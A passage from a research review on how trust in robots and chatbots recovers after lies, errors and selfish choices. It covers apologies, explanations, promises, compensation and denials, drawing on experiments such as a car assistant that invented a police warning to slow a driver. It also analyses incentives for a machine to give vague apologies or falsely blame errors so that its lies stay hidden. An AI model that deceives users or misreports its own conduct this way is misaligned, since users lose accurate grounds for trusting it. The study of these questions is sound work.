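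In one respect, the experiment probably makes recovery look too easy. Participants saw every fair return, even in rounds when they had refused to take part. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops dealing with a liar usually stops seeing evidence that the liar has reformed.

The greedy partner chose selfishly to keep all $18, not by mistake, so the study measures the effect of adding a lie to a selfish choice. Comparing dishonesty with incompetence requires a partner who sometimes fails by accident, and researchers have included such failures in games with robots.

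### A robot that loses points and a robot that takes them

The cleanest comparison comes from a search game developed by Zahra Rezaei Khavas, Paul Robinette and colleagues. As Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, describe it, a person and a robot search an area for ten rounds and collect three kinds of object:

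| Object | Team's score | Collector's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

A robot that collects red circles commits a competence violation because it is bad at the job, while one that collects pink triangles commits an integrity violation because it gains at the team's expense. The team loses 100 points either way, so if people react more strongly to the triangles, the size of the loss can't be the reason.

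The player can't see what the robot is collecting. After each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, which measures reliance. Only then does the player learn what the robot picked up. At the end, the player fills in the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which scores performance and morals separately.

Trivedi and colleagues report preliminary results from about 100 people who played the game online, in which the integrity violation had a significant effect on trust. Nagy, summarising a later manuscript by Robinette and colleagues, reports that the incompetent robot lost more performance trust, the selfish robot lost more moral trust, and the selfish robot's violation was more severe overall. This is what the diagnosticity account predicts. It also suggests that people can tell the two kinds of violation apart in a machine when the rules make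 clear who gains.

Nagy then ran her own online search game, in which the robot repeatedly committed one kind of violation and responded with one of several messages or with silence. Integrity violations harmed moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than competence violations did. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), a journal article on the same research, also reports both results. Performance trust, however, did not differ detectably between the incompetent robot and the selfish one. People seem to have taken the robot's selfishness as a sign of incompetence as well.

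That isn't unreasonable, because to someone who wants the team to win, a skilled robot that collects triangles is no more useful than a clumsy one that collects circles. The players may also have found the two hard to tell apart. Trivedi and colleagues noticed that players of the original game had to memorise what each shape did to each score, and anyone who forgot would have seen only a robot losing points. The researchers therefore designed a three-dimensional version set in an office, with a fire extinguisher, a fire and a life potion in place of the star, circle and triangle.

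These games test selfishness rather than lying. A robot that collects pink triangles makes no false statement. It may just have different priorities from the player, like the robots in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) that let people down by choice rather than by error. If selfishness alone damages trust more than incompetence does, adding a lie should damage it further, as it did between people, but the search games did not test this.

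### When poor performance does more damage

In a series of experiments for the US Air Force, however, poor performance reduced trust more than a broken promise did. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) describes a game called Checkmate, in which the participant plays a banker who lends real money to a "runner". The runner promises a return, collects boxes in a virtual maze to earn it, and sends money back.

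The runner behaved well in the first two of five rounds, let the banker down in rounds 3 and 4, and behaved well again in round 5. Depending on the group, it did one of three things in the bad rounds:

- It performed badly, running into buildings and searching places where there were no boxes.
- It collected mostly red boxes, whose earnings it could not share with the banker.
- It collected as many boxes as before but sent back less than it had promised.

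The banker got back half of the loan in every case. The first experiment to compare all three took place online, with partners whom participants believed to be human. Poor performance did the most damage on every measure. It reduced the amount people were willing to lend, and it even lowered the partner's integrity ratings more than a broken promise did.

This is a serious problem for any claim that dishonesty always reduces trust more than a mistake does. Part of the explanation may be that the banker watched the runner blunder around the maze but never learned how much money the runner had earned. A low payment after a good run therefore suggested cheating without proving it. Alarcon notes that the banker had no information about why the promise was broken. In terms of the worked example, a broken promise that might have an innocent cause is weaker evidence than a discovered lie.

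The game also depends heavily on skill. An honest runner who can't find any boxes will lose the banker's money again. The diagnosticity account is about what people conclude about someone's character, but the decision to lend also depends on whether that character matters for the task. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays might reasonably worry more about a high error rate than about a false claim in the software's advertising.

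People's expectations of machines could be a further reason. Alarcon discusses the "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines are close to flawless, which may make people less forgiving when one fails. Reeder and Brewer's account assumes that people expect even someone capable to fail sometimes. If a user thinks a reliable machine fails at only 1% of its tasks, rather than the 5% in the worked example, one error raises the chance that the machine is unreliable to 51% instead of 17%. An error would then damage trust nearly as much as a lie. But expectations of machines can't explain the first comparison, because those participants thought they were playing with people.

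Two later experiments compared human and robot partners, with conflicting results on whether people judge a robot's errors more harshly. After a poor performance, the robot's overall trustworthiness fell further than the human's in the in-person experiment, but less than the human's in the online one. The only consistent finding was that breaking a promise reduced trust in the robot and the human by about the same amount, as cheating at Battleship had in Ullman and colleagues' study.

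The in-person experiment also found that lending fell by similar amounts after all three violations. *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that people rated human and robot partners differently for ability, benevolence and integrity but did not treat them differently in the game. People's opinions of a machine's character may therefore have little influence on how much they risk on it, at least over a few rounds.

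### Can a robot betray someone?

People sometimes see a machine as dishonest when it only performs badly, and they may not feel betrayed when it is dishonest. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) reports a small experiment from the same Air Force project, in which 44 people played Checkmate with either a person or a small humanoid robot. Integrity ratings fell after every kind of violation, with no detectable difference between a partner who broke a promise and one who just played badly. Only ability ratings depended on the kind of violation, and they fell most after poor performance.

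Whether the partner was a robot or a human may also have mattered. People rated the robot's integrity lower than the human's when the runner played badly, but higher when the runner broke its promise. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot to work properly, so they see a bad performance as a failure to meet its obligations, but may not think a robot can have the intentions needed for betrayal. Participants also continued to lend more to the robot than to the human after the violation.

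This is a hypothesis worth testing. The difference in integrity ratings was not statistically significant, and the 44 people were split among six groups, with about seven in each. Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's motive was also hard to understand, since a robot has no use for money. It is much more obvious who benefits when a company's chatbot lies to make a sale.

The questionnaires may also contribute to the blurring, because a participant annoyed at losing money may give the robot lower ratings on every question.

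Still, people can sensibly remain unsure whether a falsehood was a lie or an error, as Jones and colleagues' students did. Suppose the user in the worked example knows only that an answer was false, not that it was a lie, and that both honest and deceptive machines make innocent errors in 10% of their answers. An honest machine then gives a false answer 11% of the time and a deceptive one 40% of the time, so a single false answer raises the chance that the machine is deceptive from 5% to about 16%. If she later finds proof that the answer was a lie, the chance rises to 61%, even though the machine has done nothing else wrong.

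## Does an apology restore trust after a lie?

Apologising for a lie can reduce people's trust in a machine, because the apology may be how they find out about the lie. In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested five replies that a car's robotic assistant might give after deceiving its driver. None fully restored trust, and the most effective seems to have been saying "I am sorry" without admitting the deception.

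### A false warning on the drive to hospital

Participants drove a simulated car after reading that they were taking a friend to hospital and that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the assistant said its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit, because otherwise the journey would take significantly longer. The assistant had made up the police to keep the driver from taking risks.

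Many people would tell a similar lie to a panicking friend. In *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, a doctoral thesis on robots that lie to benefit others, Rogers (2024) points out that people often lie to help one another and that a robot that learns from them may do the same.

At the end of the drive, a message told participants that there had been no police and that they now asked the assistant why it had given them false information. The researchers assigned each participant one of five replies at random:

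| The assistant's reply | Admits the lie | Apologises | Gives a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sorry that it deceived the driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is deeply sorry and asks the driver to forgive the deception | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is sorry, but it lied because the driver was upset and might have driven recklessly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I am sorry" | No | Yes | No |
| It only announces that the driver has arrived | No | No | No |

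Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before the drive and another after the reply. According to an announcement by Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, 341 people took part online and 20 in person. A comparison group of 100 online participants drove without an assistant, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the 341 include them. If they do, each reply went to about 48 people online; if not, about 68. Each reply went to only about four people in person, which is too few to compare the replies.

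The lie itself worked. People with the assistant were 3.5 times as likely to keep to the speed limit as people without it.

Accounts of the main result differ. Georgia Tech's announcement, which quotes the researchers, ranks a bare "I am sorry" above every other reply and, among the three replies that admitted the lie, ranks the one that gave a reason highest. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of 85 works, ranks the reply with no apology first and an apology that admitted a moral wrong last. Elsewhere, the review reports that the explanation had an advantage over admitting nothing, which seems to conflict with its own ranking. Both rankings put a reply that did not admit the lie at the top. It is less certain whether "I am sorry" did any better than no apology, and the announcement doesn't give the size of the differences between the replies.

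### Bad news and repair in one sentence

The five groups weren't reacting to the same offence, so the results don't show that a machine should never admit to a lie. Everyone knew that the warning had been false, but only the people who heard an admission knew that the assistant had lied. The others could blame a faulty sensor for the false report of police. According to Harland and colleagues, the researchers suggest that the admission turned an apparent malfunction into a moral violation.

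The invented figures from the earlier worked example show how large this handicap could be. The chance of deception was 16% after an unexplained false answer (odds of about 0.19 to 1) and 61% after a proven lie (about 1.58 to 1). An apology that included an admission would have to divide the odds of deception by about eight just to bring suspicion down to the level among people who never learned of the lie. Halving the odds would be a decent repair, but the person who heard the apology would still put the chance of deception at 44%.

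So the result may show that disclosing a lie lowers trust, not that admitting it is a bad way to repair trust. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all three replies that admitted the lie also included an apology. For the same reason, it can't show whether apologising for a known lie works better than only admitting it. The comparison between "I am sorry" and the arrival message does isolate the effect of an apology, but these participants probably thought they were hearing about a mistake.

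A cleaner experiment would first tell all participants about the lie, perhaps through a log from the car's manufacturer, and measure their trust. The assistant would then apologise, explain or stay silent. The fall in trust before the reply would be the effect of disclosure, and any later change, compared with the silent group, would be the effect of the apology or explanation.

A vague apology may lose its advantage when people have seen the wrongdoing for themselves. Harland and colleagues found only a few experiments on unethical behaviour by machines, and they name three, including the hospital drive. In another, by Textor and colleagues, participants who had seen a machine behave unethically found its apology unsatisfying, and one complained that it gave "no true explanation and no reasoning". In the third, by Schelble and colleagues, the machine apologised "for any negative outcomes",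 with no detectable advantage over a denial. A few comments and a null result are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that "I am sorry" did well on the hospital drive because it left the driver unaware of the wrongdoing.

### Why a vague apology pays

If users trust a machine more when it apologises without saying what it did, the company that sells it has a reason to keep its apologies vague. But a user who later finds out what the machine did may see the vague apology as a second deception.

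Suppose, with invented numbers again, that trust on a 7-point scale would stand at 4 after a full admission. After a vague apology it would stand at 5 if the lie stayed hidden, and at 2 if the lie came out. If the chance of discovery is p, the vague apology leaves average trust at

5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p

This is higher than 4 whenever p is below a third. For lies told in conversation, p may often be much lower, because the students in Jones and colleagues' study could rarely tell that a model was deceiving them when nobody showed them the right answers.

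If developers train a chatbot on the ratings users give right after each reply, and users rate vague apologies higher, training will push the chatbot towards vague apologies, even if nobody at the company plans it.

The incentive may weaken over time. Harland and colleagues discuss a model by Pak and Rovira which predicts that an emotional appeal with little information will do less for trust in the long run. The hospital drive couldn't test that, because participants rated the assistant immediately after its reply and never used it again.

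An admission may also leave the driver's trust lower but better calibrated than if she suspected a faulty sensor. Most studies would count this as a failed repair. Harland and colleagues mention an exception by Jensen and Khan, who measured how closely people's trusting behaviour matched what the system could do.

### Apologies for errors

Most research on machine apologies concerns errors, and its results are more encouraging, though they provide little direct evidence about lies. Harland and colleagues cite two experiments in which people reported more trust when a message about an error included the word "sorry". In another experiment, a robot moved suddenly and hit the person working beside it. People recovered from the stress more quickly if the robot apologised, and were less stressed by a later sudden movement.

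Several experiments have tested whether an apology restores more trust when the machine blames itself or something else. In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), 193 people played a stock-market game with an AI adviser, making 40 investment choices in five rounds of eight. After the game had built up trust and then damaged it, the adviser apologised, blaming either itself or something external. A human-like adviser regained more trust by blaming itself, while a machine-like one regained more by blaming something external.

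One possible reason is that people expect a human-like adviser to admit fault, as a decent person would, but take self-blame from a machine as a sign that it is broken. A broken machine will presumably keep giving bad advice until somebody fixes it. The experiment did not test this explanation or include a condition with no attempt to repair trust.

Other studies have had mixed results. According to Harland and colleagues, people preferred self-blame from smart speakers and robot pharmacy assistants, but one study found no significant difference between self-blame and external blame. Machines that blamed the user repaired trust poorly. In one experiment, though, blaming the user made people less likely to comply with the machine when they shouldn't, so a poor repair can still bring people's trust closer to what the machine's reliability warrants.

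Applying these findings to lies is risky, because an adviser that takes the blame for a lie admits to an integrity violation rather than a competence violation such as a bad stock tip. Blaming somebody else for the lie would usually be another lie, but the model in Jones and colleagues' experiments could have truthfully blamed the researchers, who had told it to argue for wrong answers.

### What people want a chatbot to say

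In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied the wording of apologies. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot let down a user named Alice. In one, it apparently got the time of her reservation wrong. In another, it cited a research article that didn't exist. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.

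After Alice had pointed out the problem, participants chose between two apologies at a time, from three types:

- **Rote:** the chatbot said only "I'm sorry".
- **Explanatory:** it added a cause, such as a time-zone mix-up or the biases in its training data.
- **Empathic:** it said "I'm so sorry" and described the harm, such as wasted time or unfairly limited choices.

Within each scenario, every apology came with the same correction, so the correction couldn't explain the choices.

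The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type a strength s and sets the chance that people will prefer type A to type B at

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If explanatory apologies had twice the strength of rote ones, for example, people would choose them two times out of three.

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and empathic ones to rote ones. They ranked them in the same order for the mistaken reservation. For the biased career advice, people preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one was not detectably better than a plain "I'm sorry". Some participants felt that a chatbot that cited its training data was making excuses for sexism.

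For the invented citation, there was no clear preference. The largest difference, between the explanatory and rote apologies, had a p-value of 0.04, above the threshold of about 0.017 that the researchers used to account for three comparisons.

Of the three errors, the invented citation looks most like a lie, and participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it than after the reservation error. The chatbot's explanation may have undermined itself here. It attributed the chatbot's mistakes to a lack of real-time verification, which was honest but also gave Alice reason to expect more invented citations.

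On the hospital drive, by contrast, giving a reason seems to have made the admission easier to accept. The assistant could say that it had lied to keep the driver safe, and many of Rosero and colleagues' readers excused the lie to Maria on similar grounds. Biased training data offers no such justification. An assistant that had lied to make a sale would have an even worse reason, so explaining it honestly might do more harm than admitting the lie without giving a reason.

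The study measures which apology people prefer, not how much trust it restores. Participants had to pick an apology. Whichever one they picked, Alice replied in the story that the correction sounded right and thanked the chatbot, so participants always saw the repair succeed.

### Can a chatbot apologise at all?

Some philosophers doubt that a machine's apology is worth much, even if people like it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer at most a rote apology, like the recorded one callers hear while on hold with their bank.

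Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' output with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, which include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, naming the moral principle at stake, committing to reform and feeling appropriate emotions such as guilt. Many genuine human apologies fall short of this ideal, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments to show that chatbots can't apologise at all.

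Magnus and colleagues' argument from language is that apologising is an action. An umpire's call changes the state of the game, and an apology likewise does more than report a fact. Apologising requires both beliefs about oneself and the right social standing. A chatbot writes "I" because its training data contains a great deal of first-person writing, and echoing other people's sentences doesn't give it beliefs about itself. They think the lack of these beliefs would be a problem even if chatbots had beliefs about the rest of the world.

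Magnus and colleagues also argue that chatbots lack the moral agency that an apology needs. Someone who accepts an apology treats the offender as accountable and able to change on purpose. Many chatbots forget a conversation when it ends, and if one does better next time, the improvement doesn't come from a decision it expressed in the apology. The point about memory is weaker, because some versions already carry information over from earlier chats, as Magnus and colleagues acknowledge.

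Chatbots also apologise to people who have no grounds for complaint. In one of the paper's examples, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry to hear that before asking what the topic had been.

Perhaps people could treat such output as an apology while knowing that it isn't really one. Ashktorab and colleagues, whose team included all three philosophers, do this in their experiment. They count a message as an apology if a person who said the same words sincerely would be apologizing.

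Magnus and colleagues think that pretending a chatbot is a person speaking is useful for its statements but not for its apologies. Someone can use the story of Orion the hunter to find real stars without believing in the hunter. Similarly, a user who treats a chatbot's output as testimony may learn something true about the world, but they learn nothing about the world by pretending that the chatbot is sorry.

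The best reply builds on Magnus and colleagues' concession that a chatbot's apologies would be informative if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong. They would be more useful still if they credibly signalled that the chatbot would avoid similar errors in future. Such apologies could be valuable even if the chatbot felt no remorse, just as a warning light is valuable if it comes on at the right times.

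Harland and colleagues likewise say that, to apologise, a machine must work out what it did wrong, explain why, and change its behaviour. Engineers can test for all of these without settling whether the machine feels remorse.

This reply suggests that trust repair may not depend on whether a chatbot can be sorry, though it doesn't show that one can. A driver deciding whether to believe the next police warning needs to know how the assistant will behave, and an apology would help her if it reliably indicated this. By that standard, the bare "I am sorry" was the worst of the four apologies on the hospital drive because it didn't explain what had gone wrong. But an assistant that lies about police can also lie about having reformed, so she would have to check its apologies against its later conduct.

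A chatbot's empathic apology may appeal to people even if they don't think the chatbot is sorry. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants about human-like qualities in chatbots, about two-thirds stressed that chatbots lack them. Yet participants who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology.

Harland and colleagues describe a separate objection from Kureha, who argues that it is wrong to let AI systems apologise because this shifts responsibility from the creator to the machine. They answer that when a system is highly autonomous, there may have been no human in control of the offence, and that users can tell a misaligned machine from a misbehaving company.

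The second part of that answer seems too optimistic. Many readers in Rosero and colleagues' study called only the robot deceptive, even when they had noted that someone programmed it. In Ashktorab and colleagues' survey, only 31% of participants pointed to the humans behind a chatbot when explaining how much responsibility it has for its actions. A company could avoid this confusion by apologising in its own name. Unlike the chatbot, it has the authority to promise a change to the software and the power to make it.

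## Do explanations, promises or compensation work better?

None of these strategies clearly works best, and very few of the experiments involve a lie. An explanation can restore trust when people can forgive the cause, but it can lower trust further when it reveals a choice made against their interests. Promises are risky because the system may break them. In one comparison of five replies, compensation worked better than an apology but not detectably better than saying nothing.

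### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

Anyone who honestly explains a lie has to admit that they chose to tell it. Kox and colleagues tested how people react to an admission of choice, though not after a lie. They had 44 students play scouts on two virtual military missions, following a partner who could detect hidden explosives. Half the students followed a human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot, but an experimenter in the next room controlled both characters. Partway through each mission, something exploded a few metres ahead, which startled the student but did no harm.

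In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said, "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving." Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission:

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
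|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, its ratings for benevolence and integrity almost fully recovered, and its ability rating recovered over a third of its loss. When the partner admitted that it had acted by choice, its ability rating recovered about a quarter of its loss, integrity barely moved, and benevolence fell by another half point. Results for the human and robot partners did not differ detectably, but each group had only 22 students and both partners were characters in a game.

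Oddly, admitting to a weak sensor improved the partner's ability rating. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Kox and colleagues also suggest that the admission of failure worked as an apology. The choice explanation contained no such admission, so some of the damage may have come from the partner's lack of remorse.

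These results matter for deception because a machine that deceives someone to reach a goal puts that goal ahead of the person's interest in the truth, much as the partner put speed ahead of the student's safety. If people react the same way to both choices, a truthful explanation of a lie would do little to raise the machine's integrity rating and could make it seem less benevolent.

The experiment still did not test lying, because the partner never said anything false. It did withhold its priorities until after the explosion, which Kox and colleagues say people could see as a form of deception. But the students had no particular reason to doubt its explanation, whereas someone who has just caught a machine in a lie has to consider whether the explanation is also a lie.

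The ratings also show why a deceptive machine has an incentive to pass off its choices as errors. If the partner had chosen the dangerous route and then falsely blamed its sensor, it could have expected a benevolence rating of about 3.8 instead of 2.7, as long as nobody checked the sensor.

The experiment also does not show what people would do after hearing each explanation, because the students had to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes an attempt to test this in a virtual maze, where 75 people could follow or ignore a drone's advice. So few followed it that the researchers could not run their planned analysis.

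### Some choices are easier to forgive

People may accept a choice if they approve of the reason. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to come and help. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The other half learned that the robot first had to help someone evacuate the building. In both versions, the robot became available again after 30 seconds.

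The players regularly rated their trust from 1 to 10. It fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 8.11 to 4.26 with the curt message and from 7.95 to 4.74 with the full reason. By the end of the game, trust had risen to 6.21 among players who got the curt message, who regained about 51% of what they had lost, and to 7.89 among those who got the full reason, who regained about 98%.

The difference was much smaller on a longer questionnaire that the players filled in before and after the game. Average scores fell by 6.4 points with the curt message and 5.8 with the full reason. "I'm busy" is also a rather rude reply, so some of the benefit of the full reason may have come from politeness.

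It is easier to forgive a partner for saving a stranger than for saving time, which may be why trust in this robot recovered and trust in the partner on the military missions did not. But the players could not see the robot helping anyone and relied on its own account, so a robot that made up the evacuation would presumably have regained just as much trust.

### Explanation and regret together

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) included a group that heard nothing after the violation, which neither of these experiments did. The participants, 64 civilians and 65 soldiers, watched videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone searching two abandoned buildings with advice from a drone. On the second floor of each building, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then came across a thief or a smoking bomb that failed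 to go off.

Half the participants heard the drone blame a faulty camera and say, "I am sorry this put you in danger," while the other half heard nothing. The civilians' average trust had fallen from 4.45 to 2.73 on a six-point scale. It then rose by 0.80 among those who heard the apology and by 0.34 among those who did not. The apology therefore accounts for 0.46 points, a little over a quarter of the average loss, and civilians who heard nothing regained about a fifth of the loss without any attempt at repair. In the experiment with the exploding device, some of the recovery in ability ratings may also have been unrelated to the explanation.

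The apology had no detectable effect among the soldiers. Some of them said afterwards that "I was wrong" is normal in the military but "I am sorry" is not. That explanation is plausible, but the civilians and soldiers took part in separate studies, and the effect may be the same size in both groups even though it was significant in only one. The soldiers were also all men, while the civilians included both men and women.

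The drone always expressed regret and gave an explanation together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) had already tested the two separately and together, after a robotic teammate failed to detect an approaching enemy. They concluded that trust recovered best when the teammate both expressed regret and explained what had happened. These apologies were all for errors, however, and after the lie on the hospital drive, an apology with a reason ranked below a bare "I am sorry".

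### Promises

A promise is about the future, so people can soon see whether the machine keeps it. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of broken promises. In the online experiment, a robot's words repeatedly conflicted with its non-verbal signals, as they would if it said "left" while pointing right. The robot responded with either a general apology or one that added something, such as a warning or a promise. When it broke a promise, people's trust fell significantly compared with a general apology.

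Another experiment seems to contradict this. Esterwood and Robert, in *Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021), reported preliminary results from 164 people who worked with a robot in a virtual factory. The robot picked up ten boxes, and the participant checked each serial number before the box went onto a conveyor belt. Three of the boxes were wrong. After each mistake, the robot gave the same one of four replies:

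- **Apology:** it was sorry that it had picked the wrong box.
- **Denial:** it had picked the correct box, so something else must have gone wrong.
- **Explanation:** "I see, that was the wrong serial number."
- **Promise:** it would do better next time and get the right box.

The robot that made promises later broke them, but it still ended up with the highest benevolence ratings, significantly above those of the robots that gave explanations or denials. It also scored higher for integrity than the robot that apologised. The type of reply had no detectable effect on ability ratings.

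The promises may have kept working because the robot made a mistake only about once in every three boxes, so after promising to get the next box right, it usually did. Participants could have seen the promise as kept, at least for a while. The two experiments also measured different things, and a robot that keeps promising to improve may seem well-meaning even to someone who doesn't trust it to succeed.

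In the factory experiment, participants rated the robot's integrity highest when it gave an explanation, although only the difference from denials was clearly significant. This is weak evidence that explaining a violation makes a machine seem honest, because the robot's "explanation" only acknowledged that the number was wrong and gave no reason for the mistake. Participants may have given higher ratings because the robot admitted a plain fact that it denied in the denial group. The experiment also had no group in which the robot said nothing after the mistake, so it can't show whether any of the replies repaired trust.

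A promise raises expectations, but lowering them before an error can soften the loss of trust. In the 2022 drone experiments by Kox and colleagues, the drone stated its certainty in one of the two buildings, for example by reporting that the way was clear "with 70% certainty". In the other, it reported only that the way was clear. When the advice turned out to be wrong, the civilians' trust was 0.43 points higher if the drone had stated its certainty. The soldiers showed no detectable difference. Admitting in advance that it may be wrong could be safer for an error-prone machine than promising accuracy after a mistake.

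A promise to be honest differs from a promise to perform better because keeping it doesn't depend on skill. A robot that picks the right box 70% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of getting the next three right, however sincere its promise, so incompetence is a reasonable excuse if it fails. If a machine promises to stop lying and then lies again, the promise was also false, and incompetence doesn't excuse it.

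An AI system caught lying may also struggle to get anyone to believe its promises, as the lying partner did in Schweitzer and colleagues' money game between people. No experiment described here has tested whether this happens with AI systems.

### Compensation

The evidence for compensation comes mainly from the search game that Nagy ran online. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* calls compensation the most effective of the five strategies it compares, but the detailed results in the thesis are less favourable to compensation than that suggests.

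Nagy recruited 268 people and analysed the answers of 217, split into ten groups of 14 to 28. Each player spent seven short rounds looking for gold coins in a maze with Pepper, a humanoid robot. After every round, the player and the robot each decided whether to add their coins to the team's score or keep them. Pepper proposed working as a team and did so for the first three rounds. In the last four, depending on the group, it either found no coins or found some and kept them.

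After each of those four rounds, Pepper apologised, denied responsibility, gave an explanation, offered compensation or sent no message. The compensation messages included an offer to make up for its bad performance by giving the player or the team some of its points. At the end, the players rated Pepper from 1 to 7. In each cell below, the first number is for the robot that found nothing and the second for the robot that kept its coins.

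| Reply | Performance trust | Moral trust | Willingness to work with it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3.29 / 3.39 | 3.76 / 1.90 | 3.43 / 1.77 |
| Denial | 3.65 / 3.89 | 3.75 / 2.45 | 3.71 / 3.07 |
| Explanation | 3.05 / 3.47 | 3.83 / 2.80 | 2.92 / 2.64 |
| Compensation | 4.04 / 4.27 | 4.68 / 2.46 | 5.05 / 2.84 |
| Silence | 3.75 / 4.16 | 3.86 / 3.09 | 4.00 / 2.62 |

Averaged over both kinds of violation, compensation led to significantly more performance trust than an apology or an explanation, and to more willingness to work with the robot again than an apology. It was not significantly better than silence on either measure. Moral trust did not differ detectably between any two replies. After the robot had kept its coins, which is the closest this game comes to deception, average moral trust was highest when the robot said nothing.

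Compensation may look good here partly because apologising went so badly. Players also rated the robot's honesty after every round, and over the last three rounds the apologising robot averaged 2.77, compared with 3.89 for compensation and 3.99 for silence. It had apologised up to four times without changing its behaviour. Apologies start to look insincere when the offence is repeated, and a silent robot avoids that problem.

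The explanations had a similar weakness. The robot that found no coins said in different rounds that it had got lost, that it had run out of time and that its sensor was faulty. Three different excuses for the same failure are harder to believe than one. On the military missions, people responded well when their partner blamed a sensor, but that partner failed only once and gave one reason. The robot that kept its coins had a worse problem, because one of its reasons was that it had wanted them for itself.

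Pepper also seems never to have paid the compensation it offered. In Nagy's account of the scores, the robot either found no coins or kept them all until the end, and one of the three compensation messages was only a promise to perform better and find extra coins for the team. The experiment therefore tested offers of compensation, and arguably promises, but it can't show how people react when a machine hands over something of value.

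The replies had no detectable effect on how often players shared their own coins, the game's behavioural measure of trust. However, that test was not very sensitive, because it seems to have included the first four rounds, when players had not yet heard a repair message.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) compared compensation, apology and denial in a laboratory experiment, after both incompetence and integrity violations. Denial made people more uncomfortable than compensation or apology did. People disposed to trust responded better to apologies, so the best strategy may depend on the person. In Nagy's game, compensation also reduced discomfort compared with an apology or a denial, but only when the robot had been incompetent.

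### A cause, a commitment or a cost

A true explanation can help users decide what to fix after an error, such as a weak sensor. After a lie, it identifies the goal behind the lie, which helps users predict when the system will lie again. For example, an assistant that lied because its driver was upset may well lie to the next upset driver, but users might still believe what it says about the fuel gauge.

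A promise gives the user a commitment to hold the machine to. "I'll do better" is too vague to be much use, but if a delivery robot promises to report a parcel as delivered only after leaving it at the door, the user can check whether it does. But a deceptive machine can make such a promise as easily as an honest one.

Unlike explanations and promises, compensation requires someone to pay. Even when an AI agent makes the offer, the company behind it will normally have to pay, because a machine usually has no money of its own. A single payment makes up for some of the harm, but it doesn't show that the company has reformed, since a company that plans to deceive its customers again would pay no more.

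A standing offer to pay users for each future lie they catch would separate the two companies better. Suppose the payment is $50 and users catch half of the lies. Over 1,000 reports, a machine that lies 1% of the time would tell 10 lies and cost the company $250, while one that lies 30% of the time would tell 300 and cost it $7,500. An honest company can therefore afford an offer that would be a serious risk for a deceptive one.

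The offer is less informative when users catch fewer lies. If they caught one lie in a hundred, the deceptive company would expect to pay only $150, and a single profitable lie might earn that much.

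## What happens when the machine denies it?

When nobody can prove an accusation of dishonesty, the accused person often keeps more trust by denying it than by apologising, but proof removes most of that advantage. When the robot Echo broke its promise in front of its opponents, a denial provoked about twice as much retaliation as an apology.

### Denying a rumour

Early experiments on people gave conflicting results about denial. Kim and colleagues cite some in which people who apologised were punished less, and others in which politicians accused of misconduct looked better if they denied it. The researchers suspected that whether apology or denial worked better depended on the kind of violation.

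In their film about the tax accountant, the recruiter has only heard the allegation from the accountant's former employer. The 200 students who watched it therefore couldn't tell whether it was true. They rated the accountant from 1 to 7:

| Allegation | Reply | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| She didn't know the tax rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| She didn't know the tax rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
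| She did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| She did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

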